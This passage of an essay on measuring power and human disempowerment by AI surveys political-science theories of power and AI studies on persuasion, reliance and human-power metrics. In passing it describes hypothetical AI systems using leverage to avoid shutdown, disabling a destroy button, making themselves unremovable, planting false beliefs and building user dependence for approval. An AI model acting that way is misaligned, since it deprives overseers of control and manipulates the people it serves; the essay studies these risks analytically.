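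Felsenthal and Machover give the same advice about voters. The individual scores of France, Germany and Belgium add up to 0.8125, but if the three countries agreed to always vote together, their bloc would be decisive with probability 0.75. An analyst has to treat the bloc as one voter and calculate a new score for it, because the individual scores are based on the assumption that its members vote independently.

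That assumption is especially doubtful for AI systems that share a model or training data. If ten companies deploy copies of one model with the same flaw, a review that removes one copy at a time could find that none of them matters. It would be safer to ask what would happen if all ten acted on the flaw together. Testing every group soon becomes impractical, because ten systems can form 1,023 groups and thirty can form over a billion. Reviewers therefore need some reason to expect particular systems to act together, such as a common model or a way to communicate.

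Competition can reduce the power of similar systems, but this too depends on how they behave. In a model by Hardt and colleagues, two firms that offer perfect substitutes can each have no power to steer users, because users who dislike one firm's demands can switch to the other. But if both firms' AI systems began to steer people in the same direction, users would gain nothing by switching, and the pair might have as much power as a monopoly.

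### Power and luck

An agent can get what it wants without influencing anything. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) quotes definitions by the political philosopher Brian Barry that separate the two. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is how much trying increases that probability. An agent has more power the more opposition it can overcome. On this view, if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

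The 1958 Council gives a numerical example of the distinction. If every member votes at random, Luxembourg is on the winning side half the time, entirely by luck. France is on the winning side about 66% of the time. It is decisive in 31% of cases, and in another 34% it agrees with a result that would have happened anyway (the figures are rounded). Judging power by success would make France seem only slightly more powerful than Luxembourg.

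In *Between Power and Luck*, Selck and Steunenberg (2004) asked whether the European Parliament got what it wanted through its own power or by luck, because other EU institutions held similar views. Using models of how the institutions make decisions, they found that the Parliament was rather influential under co-decision, a procedure that requires its agreement.

An AI system that always gets the budget it requests may similarly be lucky that its managers want to spend the money on the same things. We could see how much power it has only when it disagreed with them. A record of successful requests is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the system turned out to be misaligned. People can be lucky in the same way if AI systems give them what they want but people have no way to make the systems continue.

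Some cases are harder to classify as power or luck. The political scientist Keith Dowding argues that capitalists are "systematically lucky", because governments that need to win elections avoid policies that would damage the economy. Capitalists then get much of what they want without acting. *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck* (Dowding 2003) defends this idea against Barry's criticisms. Lukes and Haglund reply that politicians' prospects depend on how businesses behave, so businesses constrain governments just by operating normally. They also find it implausible to attribute an outcome to luck if it keeps favouring the same group.

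Part of this dispute is about the baseline. Lobbying may make little difference to businesses, because governments protect them whether or not they lobby, but the difference may be large if one compares the actual economy with one in which businesses could not respond to a policy by moving their investments. Lukes and Haglund have the better argument where people act out of fear of what an agent could do. Suppose engineers leave a misaligned AI running because they expect it to disrupt the power grid if they try to shut it down. The AI stays running without trying to, which is luck by Barry's definition, but the engineers would shut it down if it lost its access to the grid. An analyst who removed only the AI's actions from the comparison would miss this influence, so the analyst has to remove its ability to act as well.

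### The four test agents

| Agent | Difference it could make, compared with doing nothing | Difference if a similar agent took its place |
|---|---|---|
| Fund | Usually small changes in share prices, and none in shareholder votes | Close to zero |
| Payments operator | A change of 1 in the probability that each payment goes through | Zero while both keep the system running |
| Adviser | 0.01 per decision, if one person in a hundred acts differently | Depends on how much their advice differs |
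| Simulator | Zero | Zero |

Each of these scores covers one outcome. If an analyst instead used total variation to compare entire futures of the world, the fund, the operator and the adviser would all score close to 1. For example, the fund could almost certainly move some share price by a cent, and the adviser could almost certainly change at least one decision among a billion people.

The payments operator can strongly affect whether a payment goes through its system, but its effect on whether workers get their wages depends on whether employers have another way to pay them. If a country had only two payment systems, each run by a different operator, stopping one might do little harm, but stopping both could halt the economy.

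The adviser's influence can also grow when many decisions combine to produce one result. Suppose a candidate leads an election by 50.4% to 49.6%. If the adviser persuades one voter in a hundred to switch from the leading candidate to the other, the other candidate wins by 50.6% to 49.4%. The adviser has changed who wins by making each voter only one percentage point more likely to change sides.

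## Control of agendas and preferences

An estimate of how far an adviser can sway an election takes the candidates and voters' existing preferences as given. An agent that decided who could stand, or that shaped those preferences years earlier, might affect the result more than anyone who campaigned. Yet Dahl's formula, applied to the campaign, would assign that agent no power if it did nothing during that period. Lukes (2005), in *Power*, distinguishes three ways of exercising power, often called its three faces: winning open decisions, keeping issues from coming to a decision, and shaping what people want so that no conflict appears.

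### The three faces of power

Dahl studied open decisions in *Who Governs?* (1961), his book on New Haven. For each decision, he recorded who proposed the option the city adopted, who vetoed someone else's proposal, and whose proposals failed. He counted these as successes and defeats, and treated the people with the largest share of successes as the most influential. If there were 20 successes on school policy and the mayor had eight, the mayor's share would be 40%.

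In 1962, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this tally leaves out proposals that never reach a decision. They later defined a "nondecision" as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. For example, they described how Baltimore's mayor and business leaders used appointments and task forces to stop Black residents' demands from becoming a political threat. To detect this kind of power, an observer looks for grievances among people excluded from the political process, including grievances nobody has raised with officials, and finds out what kept those grievances from reaching a decision. Bachrach and Baratz thought that if there are no grievances, the observer has to presume that people agree with how things are.

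Lukes rejected that presumption in the 1974 first edition of his book. People may have no grievance because someone has shaped what they know and want, or because they can't imagine an alternative. Lukes calls shaping people in this way the supreme exercise of power, and thinks it often takes mundane forms, such as control of information and the way children are brought up. An observer needs evidence of what people would otherwise have wanted and of how the agent prevented them from wanting it.

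| Face of power | Example: a factory pollutes a town | What an observer would record |
|---|---|---|
| Winning open decisions | The owner defeats a clean-air law in a council vote | Who proposed, won and lost |
| Controlling the agenda | Residents complain, but the council never discusses a law | Grievances that never reached a vote, and what stopped them |
| Shaping preferences | Residents come to see smoke as a sign of prosperity | What similar people want where the owner has no influence, and how the owner changed residents' wants |

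Baldwin points out that Dahl's general definition of power already covers all three faces of power. An agent that suppresses a proposal or changes what people want also gets people to do what they would not otherwise do, and Dahl's *Who Governs?* discusses cases of both. In Baldwin's view, the dispute was mainly about how to detect power. If so, studying agenda control and preference shaping requires new kinds of evidence more than a new definition.

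### Air pollution in Gary and East Chicago

The political scientist Matthew Crenson looked for such evidence in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes discusses at length. Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring cities in Indiana, had similar populations and equally dirty air, but East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949 and Gary did not until 1962. Crenson looked for differences that could explain the 13-year gap. US Steel had built Gary and dominated its economy, while East Chicago had several steel companies. Gary also had a strong party organisation, which East Chicago lacked when it passed its law.

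US Steel seldom intervened in Gary's debate about air pollution. One campaigner recalled that the company's executives would agree that the pollution was terrible and then do nothing either way, which left the campaigners with nobody to fight. Crenson concluded that the company's reputation was enough to keep people from raising the issue for a long time, because they expected it to object. When the city finally wrote a law, the same expectation influenced its contents. The company might have had no successes at all in Dahl's tally.

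Crenson then used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities to see whether the pattern held more widely. Pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. A strong party also tended to keep pollution off the agenda, since clean air benefits everyone a little and gives a party few favours to hand out. Issues also affected one another. Cities where business development was a prominent topic tended to ignore dirty air.

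To infer power from inaction, Crenson had to show that Gary's residents would have wanted cleaner air and that something about US Steel stopped them from getting it. He thought it obvious that people would rather not be poisoned, and he used East Chicago as evidence that similar people could get a clean-air law passed. He argued that US Steel's reputation for power kept Gary from doing the same.

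The claim about what residents wanted is less secure than it looks. Baldwin notes that Lukes, in defending Crenson, repeatedly assumes that cleaner air would not have led to job losses. Steelworkers who thought it would might have put up with the smoke to keep their wages. Whether this counts as US Steel's power depends on where the threat to jobs came from. If the company could easily have afforded cleaner furnaces, but people feared it would punish the city for demanding them, their silence was an effect of its power. If cleaner steel would have meant fewer jobs whoever owned the mill, much of the silence was a response to that expected loss. The dates of the two laws don't show which explanation is right.

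Crenson's evidence also relies heavily on reputation, which can be wrong. Domhoff, in *Basics of Studying Power*, lists four signs that a group is powerful: it benefits from how things are, it holds important offices, it wins disputes, and well-informed people think it is powerful. Each sign can mislead, so Domhoff recommends using several whose errors are likely to differ. US Steel benefited from the delay and was thought to be powerful, but an analyst who looked only at offices and disputes could easily have missed its power.

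### Silence in an Appalachian valley

John Gaventa, who had studied with Lukes at Oxford, applied all three faces to one place in *Power and Powerlessness* (1980). He asked why people in a poor coal-mining valley on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee so rarely challenged a London-based company that owned most of the land. He traced the valley's history from the company's arrival in the late nineteenth century to the 1970s to learn how this lack of protest had arisen and whether people behaved differently when the company's control weakened.

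Miners in the area had rebelled in the early 1930s, when many joined a radical union, but employers and local officials defeated them. In 1969, when a reformer challenged the president of the main miners' union, members in the district voted overwhelmingly for the president. Gaventa inferred that the three faces reinforce one another. A party that wins open conflicts can use its gains to keep later challenges off the agenda, and people who lose repeatedly may stop forming demands. In the 1970s, as some residents set up their own community organisations, complaints about the company's land came into the open.

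The earlier rebellion and the later protests are good evidence that the silence between them was not simply contentment, but weaker evidence that anyone had changed what people wanted. Someone who is afraid to ask for a thing is just as quiet as someone who no longer wants it. The most discontented residents could also have moved away to find work, leaving a quieter population behind. A rapid return of old demands once the danger has passed would suggest that fear had kept people quiet, because new wants usually take longer to form.

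### The dispute over non-events and real interests

Critics doubted that anyone could study inaction without bias. The political scientist Nelson Polsby pointed out that for every event there are infinitely many others that did not happen. A researcher who studies why Gary lacked a pollution law could just as well study why it lacked an opera house. Polsby thought it reasonable to investigate outcomes that many residents wanted and failed to get, but not outcomes that only the researcher considered important. Raymond Wolfinger, another political scientist, added that if a theory predicts protest and none occurs, researchers cannot tell from the lack of protest alone whether someone's power prevented it or the theory is wrong.

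*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) adds that the idea of a nondecision mixes covert control with a general bias in how a political system works. The distinction affects whose power a study measures. A council's rules can favour landowners without any particular landowner having kept an issue off the agenda.

The idea of real interests is even more contentious. Lukes holds that people can be mistaken about their interests and that power can cause the mistake. Polsby had already objected to this kind of reasoning in 1963. An analyst who decides what a social class really wants can accuse its members of "false consciousness" whenever they disagree, and then no evidence could prove the analyst wrong.

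Lukes replies that power may be present even when it is hard to demonstrate. Every claim that someone has exercised power, including Dahl's, depends on what would otherwise have happened. In an open conflict the losers have said what they wanted, so researchers know what to compare the outcome with. In other cases they must look for indirect evidence. They can compare similar places, as Crenson did, or see what people do when control weakens, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968. They can also see whether people take opportunities to escape a low position. Lukes notes that many Untouchables, the people at the bottom of the Indian caste system, converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which offered the hope of escaping caste discrimination. These conversions suggest that not everyone accepted the hierarchy, though it may look as if they did.

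Lukes also lets people identify their own real interests through the choices they make when they are relatively independent of the party that has power over them. This largely answers Polsby, because those choices could prove the researcher wrong. But it works only if people sometimes have that independence. If one AI system advised nearly everyone from childhood, researchers might have no comparable group without it and no period of weaker control to observe. Even people who stopped using it would keep the tastes they had acquired from it.

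In the 2005 edition, Lukes withdrew his original definition of power as affecting people in ways contrary to their interests. He called it a mistake because power is a capacity that its holder may never use, and because a powerful party can also advance other people's interests. He also admitted that he had treated each party as having a single set of interests, when everyone has many that conflict. For example, a steelworker's interest in wages may conflict with their interest in clean air.

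Baldwin would leave interests out of the definition of power, and this seems the better choice for measurement. An analyst can estimate how much an agent has changed what people want without deciding what they ought to want. The estimate still requires a comparison with what they would have wanted otherwise, which may be hard to find. The analyst applies their own values later, when judging whether the change was bad for those people.

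Lukes allows that an agent can exercise power without knowing the effects of its actions, provided it could have found them out. For example, a company that sells a dangerous drug has power over life and death even if its managers don't know about the danger. But he denies that cigarette companies exercised such power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. The condition that the effects could have been known is sensible for assigning blame, but an estimate of risk should drop it, because an AI system that changed people's wants as an unforeseeable side effect would change their behaviour just as much as one that did so on purpose.

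### Effects on the other measures

Agenda control removes options before people can choose among them. Suppose that, of 100 residents, 60 most want a clean-air law, 25 want a new road and 15 want a new park. In a vote among all three, the law would win. But the agent that draws up the ballot leaves the law off, so the residents can choose only between the road and the park. Because the agent casts no vote, a voting index for this ballot assigns it no power and every resident an equal amount.

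Counting options can reveal the loss. The town could once choose among three outcomes and can now choose between two, so its empowerment has fallen from about 1.6 bits to 1 bit. But this works only if the analyst knows about the missing law. An analyst who copied the options from the ballot would conclude that the residents had a free choice.

Preference shaping is harder to detect because it moves the baseline. Suppose an AI adviser recommends the same news source for ten years:

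| | Would choose the source without advice that day | Choose it with advice | Measured influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10% | 60% | 0.50 |
| Tenth year | 90% | 95% | 0.05 |

Measured influence has fallen by nine-tenths, although far more people now choose what the adviser recommends. If the adviser caused the whole change, its influence over the ten years is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. An analyst who arrived in the tenth year might mistake the adviser for one of Dahl's chameleons, which only recommend what people were already going to choose.

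Going back to the original baseline avoids this error but creates another, because many other things can change people's tastes in ten years. A group that had never used the adviser would help separate the causes, as long as its members hadn't picked up their tastes from friends who had. Oberman models a person's growing reliance on an adviser against a fixed original baseline, but leaves for future work any changes in what the person wants.

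An agent can keep an issue off the agenda or change what people want without acquiring any resources, so resource share can miss both kinds of hidden power.

### Trials of political persuasion

Experiments can measure some changes in opinion directly, because researchers can choose at random who talks to an AI system. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statements again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

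The average effect across the tested conditions was 9.4 points. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original effect.

Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4. The more persuasive conditions also tended to be less accurate. About 30% of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive ones, compared with 16% on average. The false claims may not have been what persuaded people, because one model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up.

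It is debatable whether all of this is power. Lukes was torn about whether rational persuasion counts as power, because the persuader causes the change but the listener freely accepts the reasons. Someone who changes their mind after learning true and relevant facts may have more control over their opinions than before. This argument does not apply to someone who changed their mind because of a false claim.

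The 9.4 points are an average shift along a scale, not the percentage of participants who changed sides, and the experiments did not measure how anyone voted. The participants were taking a paid survey, and Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear how many people would choose to have long political discussions with AI in ordinary life. If one adult in twenty did and the effect was the same, average opinion across the country would move by about 0.5 points. About 0.2 points of that would remain after a month if two-fifths of the effect lasted. AI systems arguing for the other side could cancel much of this shift. But many people talk to the same assistant for months or years, and a few short conversations can't show how that affects their opinions.

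Newer systems may be more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues expected that AI might surpass even elite human persuaders, because it can produce large amounts of information almost instantly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports in its title that AI already out-persuades experts in text conversations. The effect on a country would depend on how many people had such conversations and what else they heard.

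### Signs of disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how people use an assistant that nobody has told to persuade them. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This is a narrower sense of "disempowerment" than the loss of power over one's life or over the direction of civilisation. It is rarely clear from a transcript what somebody values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for such effects, using a language model to rate each conversation from "none" to "severe". Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot,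 for example, would count as severe potential to distort beliefs.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that a user had made an inauthentic value judgement | None detected |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
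| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about software development | Below 1% |

The severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. In some conversations, users repeatedly asked Claude to write complete messages to romantic partners and relatives, then sent what it wrote. Some regretted it and felt the words had not been theirs.

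People often liked the conversations that the researchers found worrying. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher proportion of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted against their values were rated lower than average, often because the users regretted what they had done. An observer who looked only for grievances, as Bachrach and Baratz proposed, would therefore find many of the regretted messages but few of the false beliefs.

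In the same sample, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell how much of the increase came from changes in Claude and how much from changes in who gave ratings or what they were willing to disclose.

The rates are rough. Human raters agreed with the model to within one level of severity more than 95% of the time, but one level can separate a moderate case from a severe one. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell when a user followed bad advice and never came back to complain. They therefore think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low for Claude. Other assistants may have different rates.

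The study also had no control group. Someone who already believed in a plot might have gone on believing in it without encouragement, so the rates do not measure the difference Claude made. Even if Claude did strengthen many users' beliefs, that would not necessarily amount to influence over a population. An assistant that agrees with a million users who each have a different theory may strengthen all of their beliefs without moving public opinion in any particular direction.

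Neither study shows whether an AI system can change what a whole population wants. Researchers would have to compare entire communities over several years to find out, because users pass opinions on to people who have never used the system. The two studies also don't measure agenda control. An assistant that lists four ways of dealing with a bad landlord and omits a fifth may change what a tenant does without making a false claim or arguing for anything.

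### The four test agents

| Agent | Open decisions | Agendas | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | None through votes | Some, if companies drop plans that might make it sell | Little or none |
| Payments operator | None | Large, if officials fear that it will stop payments | Little or none |
| Adviser | Casts no votes, but can influence people who do | Can leave options out of its advice | Potentially large over many years |
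| Simulator | None | None | None |

The payments operator could be in the same position as US Steel in Gary. If officials expected it to halt payments as soon as they discussed a replacement, they might never discuss one, even if the operator would never have halted payments.

The adviser controls only part of the agenda, because it chooses which options to mention but people decide what to ask about. Its long-term effect on preferences could be much larger than its effect on any one decision. Its measured influence on each decision could fall to zero either because people had stopped listening or because they had come to want what it recommends. An analyst could distinguish these cases by comparing its users with similar people who had never consulted it, but with a billion users, such people might be hard to find.

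## What people can still secure for themselves

When there is nobody to compare an adviser's users with, an analyst can measure the power that people keep rather than the adviser's power. The measure is how well people could do, by their own standards, if the adviser turned against them.

People lose power when their skills fade, for example, even if no AI system gains any. Oberman therefore uses separate measures for an adviser's power (the largest shift it could cause) and a person's power (the value of what they can still secure).

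### A model of growing reliance

In each round of Oberman's model, a person does what an AI system recommends with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The share ε then changes:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is how strongly the latest message builds it. A flattering or engaging message might have a high η, while a plain answer might have an η of 0. The factor 1 − ε is the share of behaviour that does not yet follow the advice, so growth slows as ε approaches 1.

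Suppose ε is 0.5, δ is 0.05 and every message has an η of 0.1. The share rises to 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.525 after one round and eventually settles at η/(η + δ), or two-thirds. If the system stopped building reliance at that point, the share would halve in about 14 rounds.

Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later cannot work out the route alone. The driver still wants to reach the same places and may not notice any loss.

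The system can build reliance without any hostile aim. In the model it maximizes only the user's approval, and users who rely on it more rate the same answer higher. Suppose a message that builds reliance has an η of 0.1 and lowers approval by 0.1 now, because it is slightly less useful. Reliance doesn't fade, and each later round brings extra approval equal to ε. With a discount rate γ of 0.55, a permanent gain of 1 per round, starting next round, is worth 0.55/0.45 = 1.22 today. The first such message raises ε by 0.1, which is worth 0.122, more than the 0.1 lost. The second raises ε by 0.09, worth 0.110. A third would raise it by 0.081, worth only 0.099, so the system stops after two.

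A more patient system, with a γ of 0.9, would send 21 such messages and raise ε to 0.89, while one with a γ of 0.45 would send none. A test at launch would not reveal these differences, because it would find an ε of 0 in all three cases.

### Guaranteed value

A person's guaranteed value is the best result they can secure whatever the adviser says:

*W* = max over the person's plans of (min over the adviser's messages of *V*)

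*V* is the value of what follows, by the person's own standards. *W* is the highest value the person can guarantee by picking a plan, given that the adviser then responds with the messages most damaging to it. The plan covers only the rounds when the person acts on their own judgement, and it can't use anything the adviser says. The calculation holds ε at its current level.

In Oberman's smallest example, the person chooses in every round between a hard task worth 1 to them and an easy one worth 0. Left alone, they always choose the hard task. The worst the adviser can do is recommend the easy one, which the person then does with probability ε. The guaranteed value per round is therefore 1 − ε. Two rounds of building reliance at a rate of 0.1 have this effect:

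| | Share that follows advice (ε) | Guaranteed value per round |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 1 |
| After one round | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| After two rounds | 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.19 | 0.81 |

Suppose the adviser is benevolent and always recommends the hard task. The person does it every round and gets the full value of 1, as they would have alone, so someone who looked only at results would see no change. But their guaranteed value is still 0.81, because they would follow the adviser 19% of the time if it began to recommend the easy task.

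Oberman bases the worst case on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if that never happens. This is close to what Bales calls domination. The guarantee doesn't depend on knowing the adviser's aims, so it is useful when people can't tell whether a system is misaligned. However, a reader who cares only about what is likely to happen may not accept that the person with the benevolent adviser has lost anything.

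Oberman proves that as ε rises, the guaranteed value never rises, whatever the person's goals. The person therefore has no more power than before under the dominance order, and this result doesn't depend on how goals are distributed. The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person might have done anyway, which is realistic for a system that can write any text.

He also proves that if each round is worth between 0 and 1, the guarantee falls by at most ε/(1 − γ)². With a γ of 0.9, the most a person could have is 10, and an ε of only 0.05 could lower the guarantee by up to 5. Small shares can reduce it this much because one bad step may spoil every later round.

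### The loss index

To measure a person's total loss, Oberman subtracts the value they can now expect, given how the adviser actually behaves, from what they could have attained alone at the start. The difference splits into three parts:

loss = change already made to the world + guarantee lost − credit for actual help

Suppose a person could have expected a career worth 100 to them, but on an adviser's recommendation they moved to a town with fewer jobs, where they could achieve 80 on their own. They follow the adviser's advice a quarter of the time, and the worst possible advice would reduce the 80 to 60. The advice they actually get is fairly good, so they can expect 70.

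| Part of the index | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Change already made to the world | 100 − 80 | 20 |
| Guarantee lost | 80 − 60 | 20 |
| Credit for actual help | 70 − 60 | −10 |
| **Loss** | **100 − 70** | **30** |

The parts need different remedies. A permanent cap on ε would limit the guarantee lost, but it would not bring the person back from the town. Wiping the adviser's memory at intervals, so that reliance starts again from zero, also leaves past changes in place, but it can remove the adviser's reason to build reliance. In one of Oberman's examples, where reliance grows by only 0.01 a round and γ is 0.95, an adviser seeking approval would build reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15.

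The index can be 0 even when a person has lost part of their guarantee. With the benevolent adviser, the person has lost 0.19 of their guarantee, but the credit for help is also 0.19, so the two cancel. An analyst who wants to know how exposed people are to a change in the adviser's behaviour needs to report the lost guarantee separately.

### Assumptions and limits

Oberman calls the rule for reliance a deliberate caricature and doesn't fit it to data. A single ε covers everything a person relies on the adviser for, although someone may trust its advice about recipes and ignore its advice about money. Reliance also doesn't change with the quality of the advice. A driver would probably stop using an assistant that sent them into a lake, so the model can overstate the damage from obviously bad advice.

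It can also overstate the loss because people can use advice without obeying it. A driver might guess from an odd recommendation that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman leaves this response out of his model, and shows that someone who can do this can secure at least as much as the person in the model.

Skills lost through disuse have the opposite effect and make the guarantee too high. The index always compares the person with their original self, and the guarantee assumes they can still do alone whatever they could do at the start. Suppose a driver who once found the way every time now finds it only 70% of the time without help. With an ε of 0.19, the true guarantee is 0.81 × 0.7, or about 0.57. Wiping the adviser's memory would raise it to 0.7, not to 1. Oberman acknowledges that neither of his safeguards prevents this loss. The index also cannot detect the shaping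 of preferences.

### Counting the goals people can reach

Guaranteed value depends on one person's goals, which may be unknown or may change. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) count the goals a person could reach if they wanted to. They designed the metric as an objective for AI systems, which would try to raise it without guessing what anyone wants.

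A goal is a set of states that a person might want to bring about, such as all the ways of being home by six. Every possible course of events must fulfil at least one goal. A person's power, in bits, is

*W*ₕ = log₂ Σ *p*²

where *p* is the probability that the person would reach a goal if they tried, and the sum covers every goal on the list. (The exponent can be any number above 1, but Heitzig and Potham favour 2.)

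| Situation | Sum of *p*² | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A choice between two certain outcomes | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 bit |
| A choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes | 4 × 0.25 = 1 | 0 bits |
| No choice, and a coin toss decides between two outcomes | 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 | −1 bit |

Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliability. Empowerment would be 1 bit in the second situation because the person controls which coin is tossed, even though they can't be confident of getting any particular result. But all goals on the list count equally, however trivial, so someone has to decide which to include, as with the states in Thorstad's Dreamland.

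The probability of reaching a goal depends on what the person would do, and therefore on what they believe. In the model, people act partly from habit and sometimes make mistakes. They have fixed expectations of one another, for instance that other drivers will keep to the right. They assume that the AI system will do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out by a promise. This pessimism affects only their choice of action. To calculate *p*, the system uses its best estimate of what everyone, including itself, will really do.

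Suppose a system can perform task A or task B for someone who presses one of two buttons. If the buttons have no labels, the person has to guess, gets the right task half the time, and has −1 bit. If the system performs one of the tasks without asking, the person has 0 bits. If it labels the buttons and binds itself to obey them, a person who makes no mistakes has 1 bit. A system that tries to raise the metric therefore has a reason to make promises that people can understand.

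Mistakes also limit how many options are useful. With one plausible setting of the model, a person picks what they want 53% of the time from a menu of 19 options, but only 17% of the time from a menu of 100. Their power is 2.4 bits with the shorter menu and 1.5 bits with the longer one. Empowerment, which doesn't account for mistakes, would be higher for the longer menu.

The system adds up 2 to the power of −*W*ₕ for each person and tries to keep the total low. Someone with no bits adds 1, someone with one bit adds 0.5, and someone with ten bits adds about 0.001, so extra power for people who already have a lot counts for very little. If two people have one bit each, the total is 1. Taking away the first person's choice raises the total above 1, however much power the second person gains.

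That protection is weaker in larger groups. If three people have one bit each, the total is 1.5. If the system then takes away one person's choice and gives the others three bits each, the total falls to 1 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 1.25, which counts as an improvement. A follow-up paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), gives a general rule. If each person contributes 2 to the power of −ξ*W*ₕ to the total, a person's last choice is protected against gains to at most 2^ξ − 1 others who start with one bit each. Protecting it against a billion people's gains would take a ξ of about 30, but the 2025 paper uses 1.

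The system applies an exponent slightly above 1 to the total for each future moment, so that one very bad period counts for more than two moderately bad ones. It then adds up the results, giving later moments less weight.

Heitzig and Potham tested the metric in one small simulated grid, where a locked door stood between a person and their goal. The system was not given the goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way. This shows that the metric can produce helpful behaviour in a simple setting. The simulation included only one person, so it did not test how the metric balances one person's power against another's. The results about buttons and menus come from calculations.

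### Side effects of protecting human power

The 2026 paper derives the metric's form from a list of conditions, one of which is that transferring power from a stronger person to a weaker one should raise the total. It also describes unwelcome things a system pursuing the metric might do.

Suppose the system has a pause button and a destroy button, and can disable either. Heitzig and Potham calculate that in most cases it would disable the destroy button, because pressing that button would permanently deprive people of the system's help. It would usually leave the pause button working, unless people were too likely to press it or the system's help added too much to their power.

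This happens because the metric counts the system's help as part of people's own power. Suppose a person can reach 16 goals with the system's help and two without it. The metric gives them 4 bits while the system helps. If the system withdrew, they would have 1 bit, and if it worked against them, they might have less. Oberman's guarantee reflects the worst case, so the two measures can move in opposite directions as people come to depend on a helpful system. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even try to minimise people's power. The system would then have a reason to reduce people's dependence on it, and the metric would be closer to a guarantee.

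They also expect that such a system might give people false beliefs about one another. For example, if two neighbours would each save water only if the other did, it could tell each that the other is saving. It might acquire more power than the people it helps, because some of its discoveries would be useful only to a system able to understand them. It might also take power from some people to give it to others.

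Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they raise total human power as the metric measures it. This defence is weak because they also expect the metric to miss some important aspects of power, quite possibly including the ability to get rid of a system. If the metric undervalues that ability, a system could raise people's score while making itself impossible to remove.

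### Helping one person at another's expense

A measure of one person's power can also miss harm to people nearby. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied an AI assistant that helps one simulated person, the user, in a five-by-five grid that also contains a bystander. Boxes block the way, and the assistant can move them. The researchers trained some assistants to raise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then checked whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. (They used a version of empowerment based on how people actually behave, not on the best possible mix of actions.)

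The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment, out of 100 for each level of ability:

| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

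None of the assistants had any reason to harm the bystander, but some blocked its path or sat on its goal. Assistants that tried to infer the user's goal, and were able to freeze the bystander for three steps, froze it when it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues think these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference. Assistants trained to raise the user's empowerment expected the bystander to move at random, so they had less reason to stop it from moving.

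The percentages count any loss, however small, and they depend on the baseline. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved it. This counted as a loss because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box, even though the bystander would have been just as stuck with no assistant at all. The grids are also far simpler than an office or a town, so the figures don't indicate how often real assistants harm bystanders. The results still show that training an assistant to increase one person's power doesn't guarantee that other people will keep theirs.

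Yang and colleagues also trained the assistant to raise the sum of both people's empowerment. They looked at 106 layouts where an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new training raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result.

### Indicators for whole societies

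No one can yet apply any of these models to a country. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) propose more practical indicators. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems took over those roles, people could lose influence even if no AI system tried to seize power. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

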